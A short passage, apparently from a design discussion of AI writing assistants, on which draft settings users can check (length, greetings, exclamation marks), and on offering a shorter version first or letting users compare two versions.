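Controls are therefore most useful for things the user can check in the draft, such as its length, greeting and exclamation marks. They are less useful against changes that users tend to miss, such as seeming more extreme. Even a prompt written to reduce that effect barely did so.

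Showing people two versions of the same draft may work better than asking them to choose a setting in advance. A "Shorten" button already does this when the user can compare the result with the original. An assistant could offer the shorter version first and let the user add warmth or detail. That would spare recipients some padding even when the user never opens the settings, but it would annoy users who have to ask for the longer version every time.
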